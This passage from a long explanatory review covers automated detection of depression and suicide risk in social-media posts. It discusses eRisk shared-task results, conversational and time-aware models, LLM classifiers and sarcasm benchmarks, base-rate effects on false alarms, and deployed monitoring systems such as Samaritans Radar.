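| HIT-SCIR | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 8 | 0.82 |
| ELiRF-UPV | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 7 | 0.78 |
| HU | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 11 | 0.72 |
| Lotu-Ixa | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.63 |
| FU-TU-DFKI | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 11 | 0.28 |
| Capy-team | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.20 |

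HIT-SCIR's program found about 96 of the 102 depressed users and wrongly flagged about 29 of the 807 controls. The FU-TU-DFKI program found 99 but wrongly flagged roughly 480 controls. *FU-TU-DFKI@eRisk 2025* (Kara, Martín Peña and Raithel, 2025) calls this tendency overdiagnosis. The Capy-team's figures match those of a program that flags everyone.

The runner-up was a linear support vector machine, a decades-old type of classifier, which scored each user from weighted counts of words and word fragments. Casamayor and colleagues had expected their Longformer, a transformer built for long texts, to do better, but its best F1 was 0.67. They suggest that the simpler method did better partly because it could take in a user's whole record and partly because particular words are strong signs of depression. If so, much of the task can be done without understanding any conversation.

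### Did other people's messages help?

The ranking of the teams doesn't show what is lost when a post is read without its conversation, because their programs differed in many ways at once. Zi and colleagues' five runs don't show it either, because they all used the comments and differed only in the rule for raising an alert.

Larrayoz and colleagues ran a better test. Their classifier gave every message in a thread a probability of depression, and each run combined these probabilities differently. The last two columns of the table use NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which measures how high depressed users appear in a risk ranking. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and doesn't depend on a cut-off.

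| Score for each thread | Precision | Recall | F1 | NDCG after 100 threads | NDCG after 500 threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's messages only | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 80% user, 20% others | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 60% user, 40% others | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Average of all messages | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Highest score | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

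Larrayoz and colleagues conclude that the conversation is useful because ERDE and the delay before an alert improved as its weight grew across the first four runs. But ERDE50 fell only from 0.04 to 0.03, and the median alert moved only from the second thread to the first. F1 rose more clearly, but the four runs ranked users almost equally well, so most of that gain probably came from the cut-off. The researchers had set the cut-off without any conversations to test it on, and they consider it too low. If other people's messages are usually less gloomy, averaging them in lowers everyone's score, and fewer controls are wrongly flagged.

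The threads had 45 to 65 comments on average, so the run that averaged all messages mostly scored other people's writing. It may have worked because depressed users took part in threads where others were also unhappy. The score would then reflect the community, much like the forum labels of the Reddit collection, and give little information about what the user meant.

For 2026 the organisers supplied real conversations for training too. Sixteen teams took part, and the test had 523 users and 500 rounds. Among the teams that finished, HUGETIME had the best F1, 0.83, with a median alert after nine threads. UNED-GELP had an F1 of 0.82 with a median alert after four. DeepCare had a precision of 0.95, but its F1 of 0.71 implies that it found only about 57% of the depressed users. The 2025 winner's F1 of 0.85 came from a different set of users, so we can't tell from these results whether the field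 improved.

In *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2*, Yuwen Chiu compared two versions of one program, with and without other people's posts. Adding the posts raised precision from 0.71 to 0.80 and F1 from 0.69 to 0.72, while recall fell from 0.66 to 0.65. In Chiu's earlier tests of the same two versions on the 2025 users, adding the posts made no difference in one test and made ERDE50 slightly worse in another, raising it from 0.029 to 0.030.

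Chiu suggests that the conversation helps distinguish people who write sympathetically about depression from people who have it. The evidence is mixed. Among the 2025 users, nine controls who wrote sympathetically about depression received probabilities of depression above 0.97 in every version, including the one that had the conversation.

Both experiments reduced the conversation to an average. Larrayoz and colleagues averaged probabilities, and Chiu averaged the lists of numbers that represent the posts. An average loses the order of the messages and who answered whom. In the invented example, "Have you talked to anyone since the funeral?" would be one message among dozens, with no link to the reply. The results therefore give little idea of what a program could gain by reading the question together with its answer.

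### Reading the writer's history

All these programs assess a person from many posts, so their designers must decide how much weight to give older ones. The simplest method is a running average, which Larrayoz and colleagues applied to thread scores. It responds slowly to change. If someone's first 300 threads score 0.1 each and the next 20 score 0.9, the average is still only 0.15.

Zi and colleagues instead kept each user's most telling posts. Their program compares each new post with descriptions of symptoms from psychiatric questionnaires, such as "I always cry", and scores it by its closest match. It keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring posts, replacing the lowest-scoring one when a new post scores higher. The program estimates the user's risk from these posts, so a severe post still counts after ordinary ones follow it.

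This method may leave low-key posts out of its memory. When Chiu filtered posts by their similarity to the BDI-II questionnaire, the early-detection error ERDE50 doubled, from 0.027 to 0.055. The filter kept posts in which sympathetic control users used depressive language and discarded the low-key posts that revealed some users' depression. Zi and colleagues trained their filter together with the classifier, which may explain why it did better, but they did not report results without the filter.

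A time-aware model also uses the gaps between posts. One common design changes the LSTM. Before each new post, it splits the memory c into a short-term part s and a remainder, then shrinks the short-term part according to the number of days Δ since the last post:

c′ = (c − s) + s / ln(e + Δ)

In an LSTM that reduces short-term memory according to the time between posts, a memory entry of 0.8, of which 0.6 is short-term, falls to 0.66 after a day and 0.30 after a year. Despair posted last night therefore counts for more than despair posted a year ago. An ordinary LSTM can't make this adjustment because it receives only the order of the posts. Some time-aware models process the history and the new post in separate branches and combine them at the end.

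Taking time into account brought no clear benefit in eRisk 2025. One run from the DS-GT team at Georgia Tech gave recent posts more weight. After the first thread, nine of the ten users it ranked as most at risk were depressed, but after 100 threads, none of its top ten were. Both of the team's runs eventually flagged nearly every user. The HU team, from Habib University, tried a time-aware training loss, but its best run used a language model to summarise posts and BERT to classify the summaries.

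Chiu's program uses a small trained network to decide when to raise an alert. After every thread, the network receives five numbers: the current probability of depression, its latest change, its highest value so far, the round, and the number of words the user has written. The program raises an alert after three confident rounds in a row. On the 2026 test, this rule had a slightly better ERDE50 than a fixed cut-off (0.07 against 0.08) but a lower F1 (0.69 against 0.72).

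The word count in that list may be a shortcut. In Chiu's training data, depressed users had written about 2.6 times as much as controls at every round, but De Choudhury and colleagues found that depressed users on Twitter posted less than others. The difference in eRisk may come from how the collection was built, in which case a program that relies on word count would do worse elsewhere.

In these results, "early" also means only early in a user's record. The depressed users' records cover about 1,695 days on average, or four and a half years, and one label applies to the whole record. When an alert comes after eight threads, the illness may have begun long before or may still be years away. After a single thread, the ten users whom Zi and colleagues' program ranked highest were all depressed, so some records probably open with plain signs of illness.

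Predicting suicidal ideation before it appears is a different task. Researchers would need to know when each person first expressed it and train only on posts before that date, as De Choudhury and colleagues did with the reported onset of depression. They would also need to remove earlier hints of suicide, or the program could score well by finding ideation already present. The eRisk test does neither, so a high score on it is not evidence that a program can predict a crisis.

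### What context costs

Including the conversation makes the input much longer. A thread involving a depressed user had about 65 comments of 34 words each, or roughly 2,900 tokens in total. BERT-style transformers usually accept 512 tokens, less than a fifth of such a thread. Longformer accepts 4,096, enough for one thread and part of the next, but the average depressed user had 398 threads. When Casamayor and colleagues' Longformer reached its input limit, it repeated its last answer for the remaining rounds.

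The 2025 teams took between eight and a half hours and nine days to finish the test. Chiu's program finished the 2026 test in 1 hour 26 minutes because it adds each new post to a running average, which discards the order of the posts, instead of processing the old ones again.

Waiting for more evidence delays the alert. When Zi and colleagues required three high scores in a row instead of one, precision rose from 0.72 to 0.77 and the median alert moved from the fourth thread to the eighth, about two and a half weeks later at the depressed users' average pace. Casamayor and colleagues saw a sharper trade-off with one Longformer. When it raised its alerts after the first thread, its precision was 0.37 and its recall 0.62. When it had to read a minimum amount of text first, its precision rose to 0.83 but its recall fell to 0.47.

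A classifier can also flag a user because of what other people wrote. By the formula in their paper, Larrayoz and colleagues' worst run scored each thread by its single most depressive message, whoever wrote it, and its precision fell to 0.15. Long threads make such errors likely. If a classifier wrongly marked 1% of harmless comments as depressive, and its errors were independent, it would mark at least one comment in 48% of harmless threads with 65 comments.

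Finally, reading posts in context requires collecting far more private text. The 2025 collection holds 278,596 threads and, going by the averages, about 13 million comments, or more than 14,000 for each of the 909 people under assessment. People who were not being assessed wrote most of these comments. A platform that treats worried replies as a warning sign also uses messages from its users' friends. When someone writes "Please pick up your phone" to a friend, the program records the message as evidence about that friend's health.

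## Do large language models read what the hybrid networks miss?

Large language models (LLMs) avoid some of the errors described so far because they receive each post as its writer typed it. The laughing emoji, the capitals in "Big WIN for everyone!!" and words such as "but" and "not" all reach the model, which was also trained on slang that a 2,000-word vocabulary leaves out. It is harder to establish whether the model interprets the post correctly, because results vary greatly with the wording of the instructions and few tests contain both jokes and hints written by real people.

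### How an LLM produces a label

An LLM is a transformer that estimates how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next. To use one as a classifier, a researcher writes a prompt that defines the categories, adds the post and stops where the answer should begin. Feng, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA*, ended their prompt with "Risk level:" and compared the model's scores for four possible next words: Indicator, Ideation, Behavior and Attempt. Softmax, the same formula that produces attention weights, turns these scores into probabilities. If the four scores for an invented post are 1.0, 2.5, 1.4 and −1.0, the probabilities are 0.14, 0.63, 0.21 and 0.02, so the label is Ideation.

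A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions, and a few-shot prompt also includes a few labelled posts. Neither changes the model's weights, whereas fine-tuning adjusts them by continuing the training on labelled posts. Adjusting billions of weights takes a lot of memory and computation, so researchers often freeze them and train a small addition, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It replaces a grid of weights W with W + BA, where B and A are two thin grids. If W is 4,000 by 4,000, it holds 16 million weights, while B and A with a width of 8 hold 64,000 in total. Feng and colleagues also compressed the frozen weights, which let them train a model with 72 billion weights on a single graphics processor.

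### Irony as a gap between words and expectations

Broad training could help with irony because irony depends on knowing how people normally feel about a situation. Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, express this as a rule. A text is sarcastic if

sgn(M) ≠ sgn(E)

M is how positive the words are when taken literally, from −1 to 1, and E is how positive the situation would normally be. The function sgn gives only the sign, and values within 0.05 of zero count as neutral. For the invented post "Happy to report nobody will have to put up with me much longer. Big WIN for everyone!!", M might be 0.8 and E −0.9. A hybrid network can estimate M from "happy" and "win". Estimating E requires knowing that people who say others merely put up with them are usually unhappy. An LLM has a good chance of making that connection because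 it has processed so many novels, forums and advice columns.

Inoshita and Mizuno use separate prompts to estimate the literal meaning, the likely situation, the normal reaction to it and the writer's intention. A simple statistical model then combines the resulting numbers. The LLM guesses the situation from the text alone, so for "That's it, I'm out. Thanks for everything" it would have to guess whether the writer is leaving a card game or saying a final goodbye. The rule also detects irony rather than danger, since a complaint that thanks a bus driver for leaving early has the same mismatch as the post about the "Big WIN".

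A model may need prompting to use what it learned in training. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) covers three open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Some prompts explained the philosopher Paul Grice's theory that listeners work out what a speaker means by assuming that people try to be truthful and relevant. Compared with a plain prompt, these prompts raised the models' scores on irony questions from 0.55 to 0.73, from 0.47 to 0.70 and from 0.40 to 0.55. On questions about deceit, all three models scored lower with the theory than without it.

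### BERT first, then a vote

LLMs are slower and more expensive to run than small networks, so it makes sense to save them for difficult posts. Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues built such a system in *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025). They took 231,998 posts from SuicideWatch and r/teenagers, nearly the same collection that Bhuiyan and colleagues used, and fine-tuned BERT on 80% of them. In the first stage, BERT classifies every post, and the system accepts its answer if the post is short and BERT is confident. This stage settled 15,681 of the 23,200 test posts (67.6%).

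The other posts go to a second stage, which has two versions. In one, an LLM judges each post three times, prompted once to be extremely sensitive, once to be cautious and once to give a balanced expert opinion. The answers count equally, and BERT's answer breaks any tie.

In the cheaper version, an LLM fills in a form with six fields: suicidal intent, level of distress, a plan, metaphor, hints of farewell and a short explanation. The program converts the form to numbers, using only the length of the explanation, and passes them to simple classifiers that vote together with BERT. Song and colleagues capped BERT's share of the vote at one half and chose the weights that gave the best F1 on validation posts. BERT received 0.5 and a random forest, a collection of decision trees, received 0.35.

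They tested the system on the Reddit posts and on DeepSuiMind, a collection of 1,605 posts that express suicidal ideation only indirectly. The table gives the published results and adds the share of the r/teenagers posts that each method must have flagged, calculated from its recall and F1:

| Method | Recall on Reddit | F1 on Reddit | r/teenagers posts flagged | Recall on DeepSuiMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
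| GPT-5, balanced prompt | 84.8% | 85.4% | 14% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5, cautious prompt | 89.9% | 87.8% | 15% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5, sensitive prompt | 99.98% | 71.0% | 82% | 99.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, balanced prompt | 90.5% | 91.9% | 6% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, cautious prompt | 93.4% | 93.2% | 7% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, sensitive prompt | 99.7% | 78.6% | 54% | 97.9% |
| BERT alone | 96.7% | 97.4% | 2% | 88.5% |
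| Two stages, form and classifiers | 98.1% | 98.0% | 2% | 99.4% |
| Two stages, LLM votes | 98.7% | 97.6% | 4% | 99.9% |

GPT-5 found 52% of the implicit posts with one prompt and 99% of the same posts with a more sensitive one. With the second prompt, it also flagged about 9,500 of the 11,597 test posts from r/teenagers. Its F1 on Reddit was then 71.0%, barely above the 66.7% of a program that flags everything. The prompt mainly changed how readily GPT-5 flagged posts.

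GPT-5 flagged more posts with the cautious prompt than with the balanced one. The cautious prompt tells the model to assume that a post is not suicidal, but to lean towards "suicide" when several signs of distress combine. It also lists "teenage exaggeration" as a reason not to flag a post, which is a useful hint when all the non-suicidal posts come from a forum for teenagers.

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, matched the labels better than GPT-5, from 2025, with both the balanced and the cautious prompt. GPT-5 may have required stronger evidence than the labels, which count every SuicideWatch post as suicidal regardless of its content.

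### What DeepSuiMind cannot test

All 1,605 posts in DeepSuiMind are positive, so a program that flags everything gets a perfect score. Because false alarms are impossible, precision is always 100% and F1 depends only on recall. The 99.9% for the LLM votes means the system missed one post. The results don't show how often it would flag a joke, but the sensitive prompt's 82% on r/teenagers suggests this could happen often.

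Li and colleagues, who created DeepSuiMind, also used LLMs to generate its posts from psychological theories about automatic negative thoughts and people's unconscious associations with death. The hints in these posts may be more regular than those in posts by people, and another LLM may recognise them more easily. The posts are also longer, averaging about 420 tokens compared with 168 for the Reddit posts. BERT received at most 256 tokens, so it did not process the end of a typical DeepSuiMind post, which could explain some of its misses.

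The second stage added little on real posts. Among the 7,519 Reddit posts that BERT passed on, BERT alone had an F1 of 97.2%, the LLM votes lowered it to 96.6%, and the classifiers with the form raised it to 97.4%. Few of these posts were doubtful, because the program also passes on every long post, however confident BERT is. Sending uncertain posts to a more capable judge, who can also be a person, is still a sensible design.

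### Real posts that include jokes

*Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky* (Chhetri, Dutta and Das, 2026) tested an LLM on the kind of material that DeepSuiMind lacks. The researchers collected posts from Bluesky, a social network similar to X, by searching for words related to suicide or mental health, so the results included news, campaigns, fiction and jokes as well as personal statements. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, labelled every post, and two people checked a sample. A post counted as a case only if the writer was clearly speaking about themselves.

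| | Suicidal ideation | Any mental health disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Posts checked | 276 | 250 |
| Cases according to people | 65 | 43 |
| Cases the model found | 36 (55%) | 42 (98%) |
| Non-cases the model flagged | 2 of 211 (1%) | 110 of 207 (53%) |

The same model made opposite mistakes on the two tasks. It flagged almost none of the jokes and news items about suicide, but missed nearly half of the people who wrote about their own suicidal thoughts. On the broader task of detecting mental health disclosure, it flagged more than half of the posts in which nobody disclosed anything. The two checkers had no clinical training and agreed much better on suicidal ideation (a kappa of 0.76) than on disclosure (0.60).

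Chhetri and colleagues give no separate result for jokes. Their rules also exclude statements too ambiguous to count as clear disclosures, so many hints would be labelled non-cases. DeepSuiMind contains hints but no jokes. Chen and colleagues labelled suicide memes for both irony and severity, which comes closer to what is needed, but the memes are mostly pictures with captions.

### Sarcasm benchmarks

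Small trained models did better in early tests. In 2024, SarcasmBench compared eleven LLMs with eight smaller pre-trained models on six datasets. According to the summary in *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), the LLMs did worse than the smaller models, which had been trained on the task, and GPT-4 was clearly the best LLM.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RAM-SD*, obtained a similar result with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on four collections of online debates, tweets and television dialogue. They did better with a more elaborate system that also used GPT-4o. For each text, the system retrieves the three most similar sarcastic and three most similar non-sarcastic examples from the training data, and an LLM explains each one. The system then uses further prompts to examine the text from several angles and a final prompt to decide whether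 it is sarcastic.

| Method | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa (a relative of BERT), fine-tuned | 70.4% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, told to look for contradictions | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o in the full system, without retrieved examples | 75.1% |
| GPT-4o in the full system | 77.7% |

Compared with the plain prompt, GPT-4o scored about 10 points higher in the full system and about 12 points lower when told to reason step by step, so its plain-prompt result was well below its best. The full system scored lowest, at 69.3%, on television dialogue, the only one of the four collections that includes the surrounding conversation.

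In *Small Wins Big*, Majumder and Sen (2026) found a larger advantage for a small model on Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English common on Indian social media. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, reached 84% accuracy after fine-tuning. Four open LLMs (Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 3 and Phi 4) reached between 50% and 62% on a test set where guessing gives 50%.

The comparison is less informative than it looks. The texts are headlines from The Onion and HuffPost, the same sources Nadeem and colleagues used, and Gemini 2.5 Pro translated them into Hinglish. DistilBERT was trained on more than 18,000 headlines from these sites, so it could learn each site's style, whereas the LLMs had only a short prompt and sometimes a few examples. Llama's results without examples suggest it gave nearly every headline the same answer. The LLMs also did better on the English originals, with 61% to 69% accuracy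 without examples.

In other tests, LLMs come close to perfect scores. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) tested 59 models on sorting 1,000 invented posts about academic research into categories such as praise, criticism and sarcasm. The best of the cheap models agreed with 97% to 99% of the labels, but Llama 3.2 3B, which can run on a laptop, agreed with only 4% of the labels on the hardest sarcastic posts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, and a post was kept only if those two models and Claude Opus 4.1 gave it the same label. This removed posts on which good readers might disagree.

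No published sarcasm benchmark seems to include a model released in 2026. The figures above are for models from 2025 and earlier, so they cannot show how well current models recognise sarcasm.

### Instructions or fine-tuning?

Fine-tuned models usually match a dataset's labels better than LLMs that only receive instructions. In AlSaad and colleagues' study of depression subtypes, each LLM's label was the majority vote over five versions of the prompt. Llama-3-8B put 49% of the tweets labelled as atypical depression, and 27% of those labelled as no depression, into the bipolar category, so only 44% of its bipolar labels were correct. Fine-tuned RoBERTa's bipolar labels were 93% correct, and it found 97% of the tweets labelled as major depression, compared with Llama's 53%. Much of RoBERTa's advantage may come from learning the annotators' labelling habits.

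The gap can be much smaller. In *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 27B, with no special training, identified emotions related to depression with an F1 of 0.75. A fine-tuned BART, an older transformer, scored 0.80.

LLMs can also be fine-tuned. In October 2026, Feng and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on the same 1,635 SuicideWatch posts by 153 people, which trained annotators had sorted into the four levels. They always tested on people whose posts were not in the training data. MentalRoBERTa, a version of RoBERTa with extra training on mental health forums, reached a weighted F1 of 0.76. Qwen2.5, an open LLM from 2024, reached 0.83, and averaging the probabilities from its 32- and 72-billion-weight versions raised this to 0.84. The LLM could process up to 1,024 tokens of a post and MentalRoBERTa only 512, which may account for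 part of the difference.

The definitions of the levels limit what we can conclude from this about hints. A post is labelled "Indicator", the lowest level, if it does not mention suicide explicitly, and 37% of the posts have this label. A writer who only hints at suicide therefore belongs in the lowest level, and a model that learns the labels well will put such people there.

### Recent models and a psychiatrist

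In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) tested two 2026 models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, along with older ones. They gathered 516 SuicideWatch posts during one week in May 2026. Jungjin Kim, a psychiatrist, assigned each post to one of four risk levels, which have the same names as Feng and colleagues' levels but different definitions. The second level, Ideation, includes writers who feel like a burden or wish they did not exist, so a post that only hints at suicide can be rated above the lowest level.

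The table includes quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts an error of two levels four times as much as an error of one. The last column groups the two most severe levels together and the two mildest together. The bottom row shows calculated scores for a program that gives every post the most severe label.

| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Weighted kappa | F1 for the two severe levels |
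|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.1% | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 52.4% | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.6% | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o | 51.2% | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, step-by-step reasoning | 45.0% | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Word counts with logistic regression | 56.8% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 49.4% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
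| Always "Attempt" | 41.1% | 0.15 | 0 | 0.79 |

The LLMs that only received instructions separated the four levels better than the filter or the word counts, as measured by macro-F1, but most of them did worse at the coarser task of telling severe posts from mild ones. Fable 5 scored 0.77, slightly below a program that calls every post severe, because it rated many severe posts as mild. Gemini 2.5 Flash also tended to rate severe posts too low. Even when the prompt told it to choose the higher level when in doubt, it recognised only 94 of the 212 posts in the most severe group.

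All the methods did worst on Ideation, the level where the invented "Big WIN" post would belong. The best F1 score for Ideation was 0.32, and the word-count method never chose that level. There were only 54 Ideation posts, and Krishnan and colleagues point out that the line between passive suicidal thoughts and general distress is often unclear from the text alone.

Extra reasoning lowered Haiku's scores on these long posts but raised its accuracy from 72.1% to 76.5% on 405 single sentences written by a clinician. GPT-5.5 had the highest weighted kappa on those sentences, 0.90. Adding 32 labelled posts to the prompt raised Haiku's weighted kappa from 0.70 to 0.77 on the 452 real posts not reserved as examples.

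Psychiatrists agreed with one another more closely than any model agreed with Kim on the Reddit posts. Kim and two colleagues independently rated 20 randomly chosen posts. The weighted kappa for each pair was between 0.94 and 0.96, and their ratings never differed by more than one level. Twenty posts are too few for a precise estimate, but these figures are well above Haiku's 0.70.

Kim also wrote the definitions and the prompt before rating any posts. A model that followed the prompt well therefore had an advantage over the filter, which never received the definitions. The psychiatrists worked from the text alone, as the models did. Every post came from a crisis forum, so the study does not measure how often these models would flag jokes posted elsewhere.

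### From single posts to a questionnaire

In *Words Are the Voice of the Mind*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an LLM predict Reddit users' answers to the BDI-II depression questionnaire from their posting history. The data came from the 2020 and 2021 eRisk competitions. The users had filled in the questionnaire themselves, so the labels do not depend on anyone's reading of the posts.

In the simpler method, a program finds the posts most similar to each of the 21 questions and the LLM chooses an answer from 0 to 3. Xu and colleagues added two steps. An LLM first works through the whole history and writes a portrait of the person's habits and way of expressing themselves. It then rewrites each question in everyday language, so that the search can find posts that describe a symptom without using clinical words. The answers add up to a total score, which places the person in one of four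 categories from minimal to severe. The table gives the share of people in the correct category:

| Model | 2020, simpler method | 2020, added steps | 2021, simpler method | 2021, added steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.9% | 36.2% | 18.8% | 52.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 22.9% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 35.7% | 35.7% | 35.0% | 45.1% |

With the simpler method, the two large models did worse than the much smaller DeepSeek model and worse than random guessing among four categories, which would be right 25% of the time. The added steps helped both large models considerably. An older method that relies on hand-annotated posts still did better in 2020, at 50.0%, and nearly as well in 2021, at 51.3%.

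The 2021 comparison may also overstate how well the new method did. The method's percentages correspond to whole numbers of people only if there were 69 or 71 of them, while the other methods' percentages fit 80. If Gemini's 52.1% means 37 correct out of 71, counting the nine missing people as errors would lower it to 46.3%. On individual questions, Gemini with the added steps chose the same answer as the person 43% of the time in 2020 and 33% in 2021.

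## What happens when such a system is run on real people?

In most of the collections described so far, at least one post or person in ten was a case. The share is far smaller on a social network, so the same program raises many more false alarms for each correct flag there, even if its recall and specificity stay the same.

### From recall and specificity to correct flags

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on the recall r, the specificity s and the base rate b, which is the share of posts that are true cases:

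precision = r × b / [r × b + (1 − s) × (1 − b)]

The term r × b is the share of all posts that are cases and are flagged, and (1 − s) × (1 − b) is the share that are not cases but are flagged.

The specificity of Bhuiyan and colleagues' network follows from its precision and recall. Half of the test posts were suicidal, so b cancels out:

1 − s = r × (1 / precision − 1) = 0.94 × (1 / 0.9458 − 1) = 0.054

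The network therefore flags about 5.4% of non-suicidal posts. The table applies these rates to a million posts:

| Base rate | Cases | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 500,000 | 470,000 | 26,900 | 94.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 94,000 | 48,500 | 66% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,400 | 53,300 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 940 | 53,800 | 1.7% |

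At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, a reviewer who spent one minute on each flag would work for more than 900 hours to find 940 cases. The real workload could be higher, because the 5.4% false-positive rate comes from posts in a forum for teenagers, and a social network would probably flag a larger share of the harmless posts by people who are ill or bereaved.

False alarms also add up for each person. If the network flags 5.4% of someone's harmless posts and its errors are independent, that person has a 67% chance of at least one false flag after 20 such posts.

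Raising the cut-off removes false alarms but loses cases. How many it loses depends on how the scores are spread, which Bhuiyan and colleagues do not report in enough detail. A rough estimate is possible if the scores of suicidal and non-suicidal posts follow two bell curves of equal width (after a suitable rescaling). The published recall and false-positive rate then fix the distance between the curves. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a million posts would give:

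| Recall | Non-cases flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Missed cases | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 5.4% | 940 | 53,800 | 60 | 1.7% |
| 80% | 1.0% | 800 | 10,100 | 200 | 7.3% |
| 50% | 0.08% | 500 | 780 | 500 | 39% |

With the strictest cut-off, a review team could manage the flags but would never see half the cases. The last row is also the least certain, because it depends on the few harmless posts with the highest scores, which probably include jokes about dying.

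### Predicting suicide from medical records

Medicine has the same problem with rare events. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of programs that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases.

Seventeen of them were case-control studies, in which researchers choose people who are known to have harmed themselves and compare them with others, often in equal numbers. The rest were cohort studies, which take a whole group of people and count how many of them go on to harm themselves. Spittal and colleagues took realistic base rates from the cohort studies (0.7% for suicide, 2.1% for self-harm and 1.6% for studies that combined the two) and used them to calculate the share of correct flags for both designs:

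| Outcome | Design | Recall | Specificity | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Cohort | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm | Cohort | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Self-harm | Case-control | 82% | 91% | 16% |
| Suicide or self-harm | Cohort | 46% | 93% | 9% |

In the cohort studies, the programs missed more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died. Recall was much higher in the case-control studies, but that design tends to overstate accuracy, and the balanced Reddit collection resembles it.

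Spittal and colleagues also report the likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false-positive rate and shows how much a flag raises the odds that someone is a case. The pooled ratios lay between 6.5 and 9.9, and Bhuiyan and colleagues' figures imply about 17. The higher ratio does not mean that posts predict suicide better than medical records do, because the programs have different targets. The medical programs used health records, insurance claims and registries to predict a death or a hospital visit weeks or years later, and Spittal and colleagues excluded studies that looked only at suicidal ideation. A program that reads posts has to recognise what the writer is expressing now, so its flag can be correct even if the writer never attempts suicide.

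Predicting suicide deaths in the general population is harder still. About one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, so with a likelihood ratio of 10, only 0.1% of flags would be correct. A ratio of 17 would raise that to 0.17%. But a post can reveal a crisis on the night it happens, unlike a medical record from last month.

Spittal and colleagues conclude that the programs are not accurate enough to screen for suicide risk or to decide who gets treatment. They recommend assessing the needs of everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm. They judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias, but better studies would be unlikely to raise the estimates.

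The best counter-argument is that such a test could still be worth the money. Spittal and colleagues discuss a simulation in which contacting and following up flagged patients was cost-effective even if the test found only 17% of cases, provided its specificity was 95%. For cognitive behavioural therapy, a form of talking treatment, the test had to find 36%. The pooled cohort results meet both thresholds. Spittal and colleagues reply that most people who need help would still fall below the cut-off, and that a "low risk" label may falsely reassure their doctors.

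How accurate a flag must be depends on the response it triggers. An unneeded message with a helpline number does little harm, but an unneeded police visit can frighten someone and expose their private life to neighbours or family.

### Who receives the flag

Organisations have been running such systems since 2014, with very different arrangements for what follows a flag:

| System | What it scans | Who receives the flag | What can follow |
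|---|---|---|---|
| Samaritans Radar (2014) | Tweets by everyone a subscriber follows | The subscriber | The subscriber contacts the writer, or does nothing |
| Facebook (since 2017) | Posts, live videos and comments | Company reviewers | Offers of support, or a call to emergency services |
| Tree Hole Action on Weibo (since 2018) | Comments on a page where people confide despair | Volunteers | Messages to the writer, or contact with people who know them |
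| School monitoring software | Pupils' writing on school accounts and devices | School staff | A talk with the pupil, or a call to parents or the authorities |
| Meta's parent alerts (2026) | Teenagers' searches and chats with an AI assistant | Supervising parents | A conversation at home |

### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, a British helpline charity, launched Radar on 29 October 2014. Twitter users who signed up received an email when someone they followed posted a phrase from a list. The email linked to the tweet and to advice on offering support. According to Cardiff University's *Collaborative Online Social Media Observatory contributes to potentially life-saving mobile app* (2014), the university's researchers derived the phrases using text mining and machine learning.

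Samaritans wanted to give people a second chance to notice a friend's tweet. It also cites a 2013 study that found an association between the rate of at-risk tweets and suicide rates, but this does not show that any particular tweet comes from someone in danger.

Radar scanned people's tweets without telling them or asking for their consent. The charity argued that the tweets were public and that subscribers could have seen them anyway. Others in the charity sector praised it for bringing its work online.

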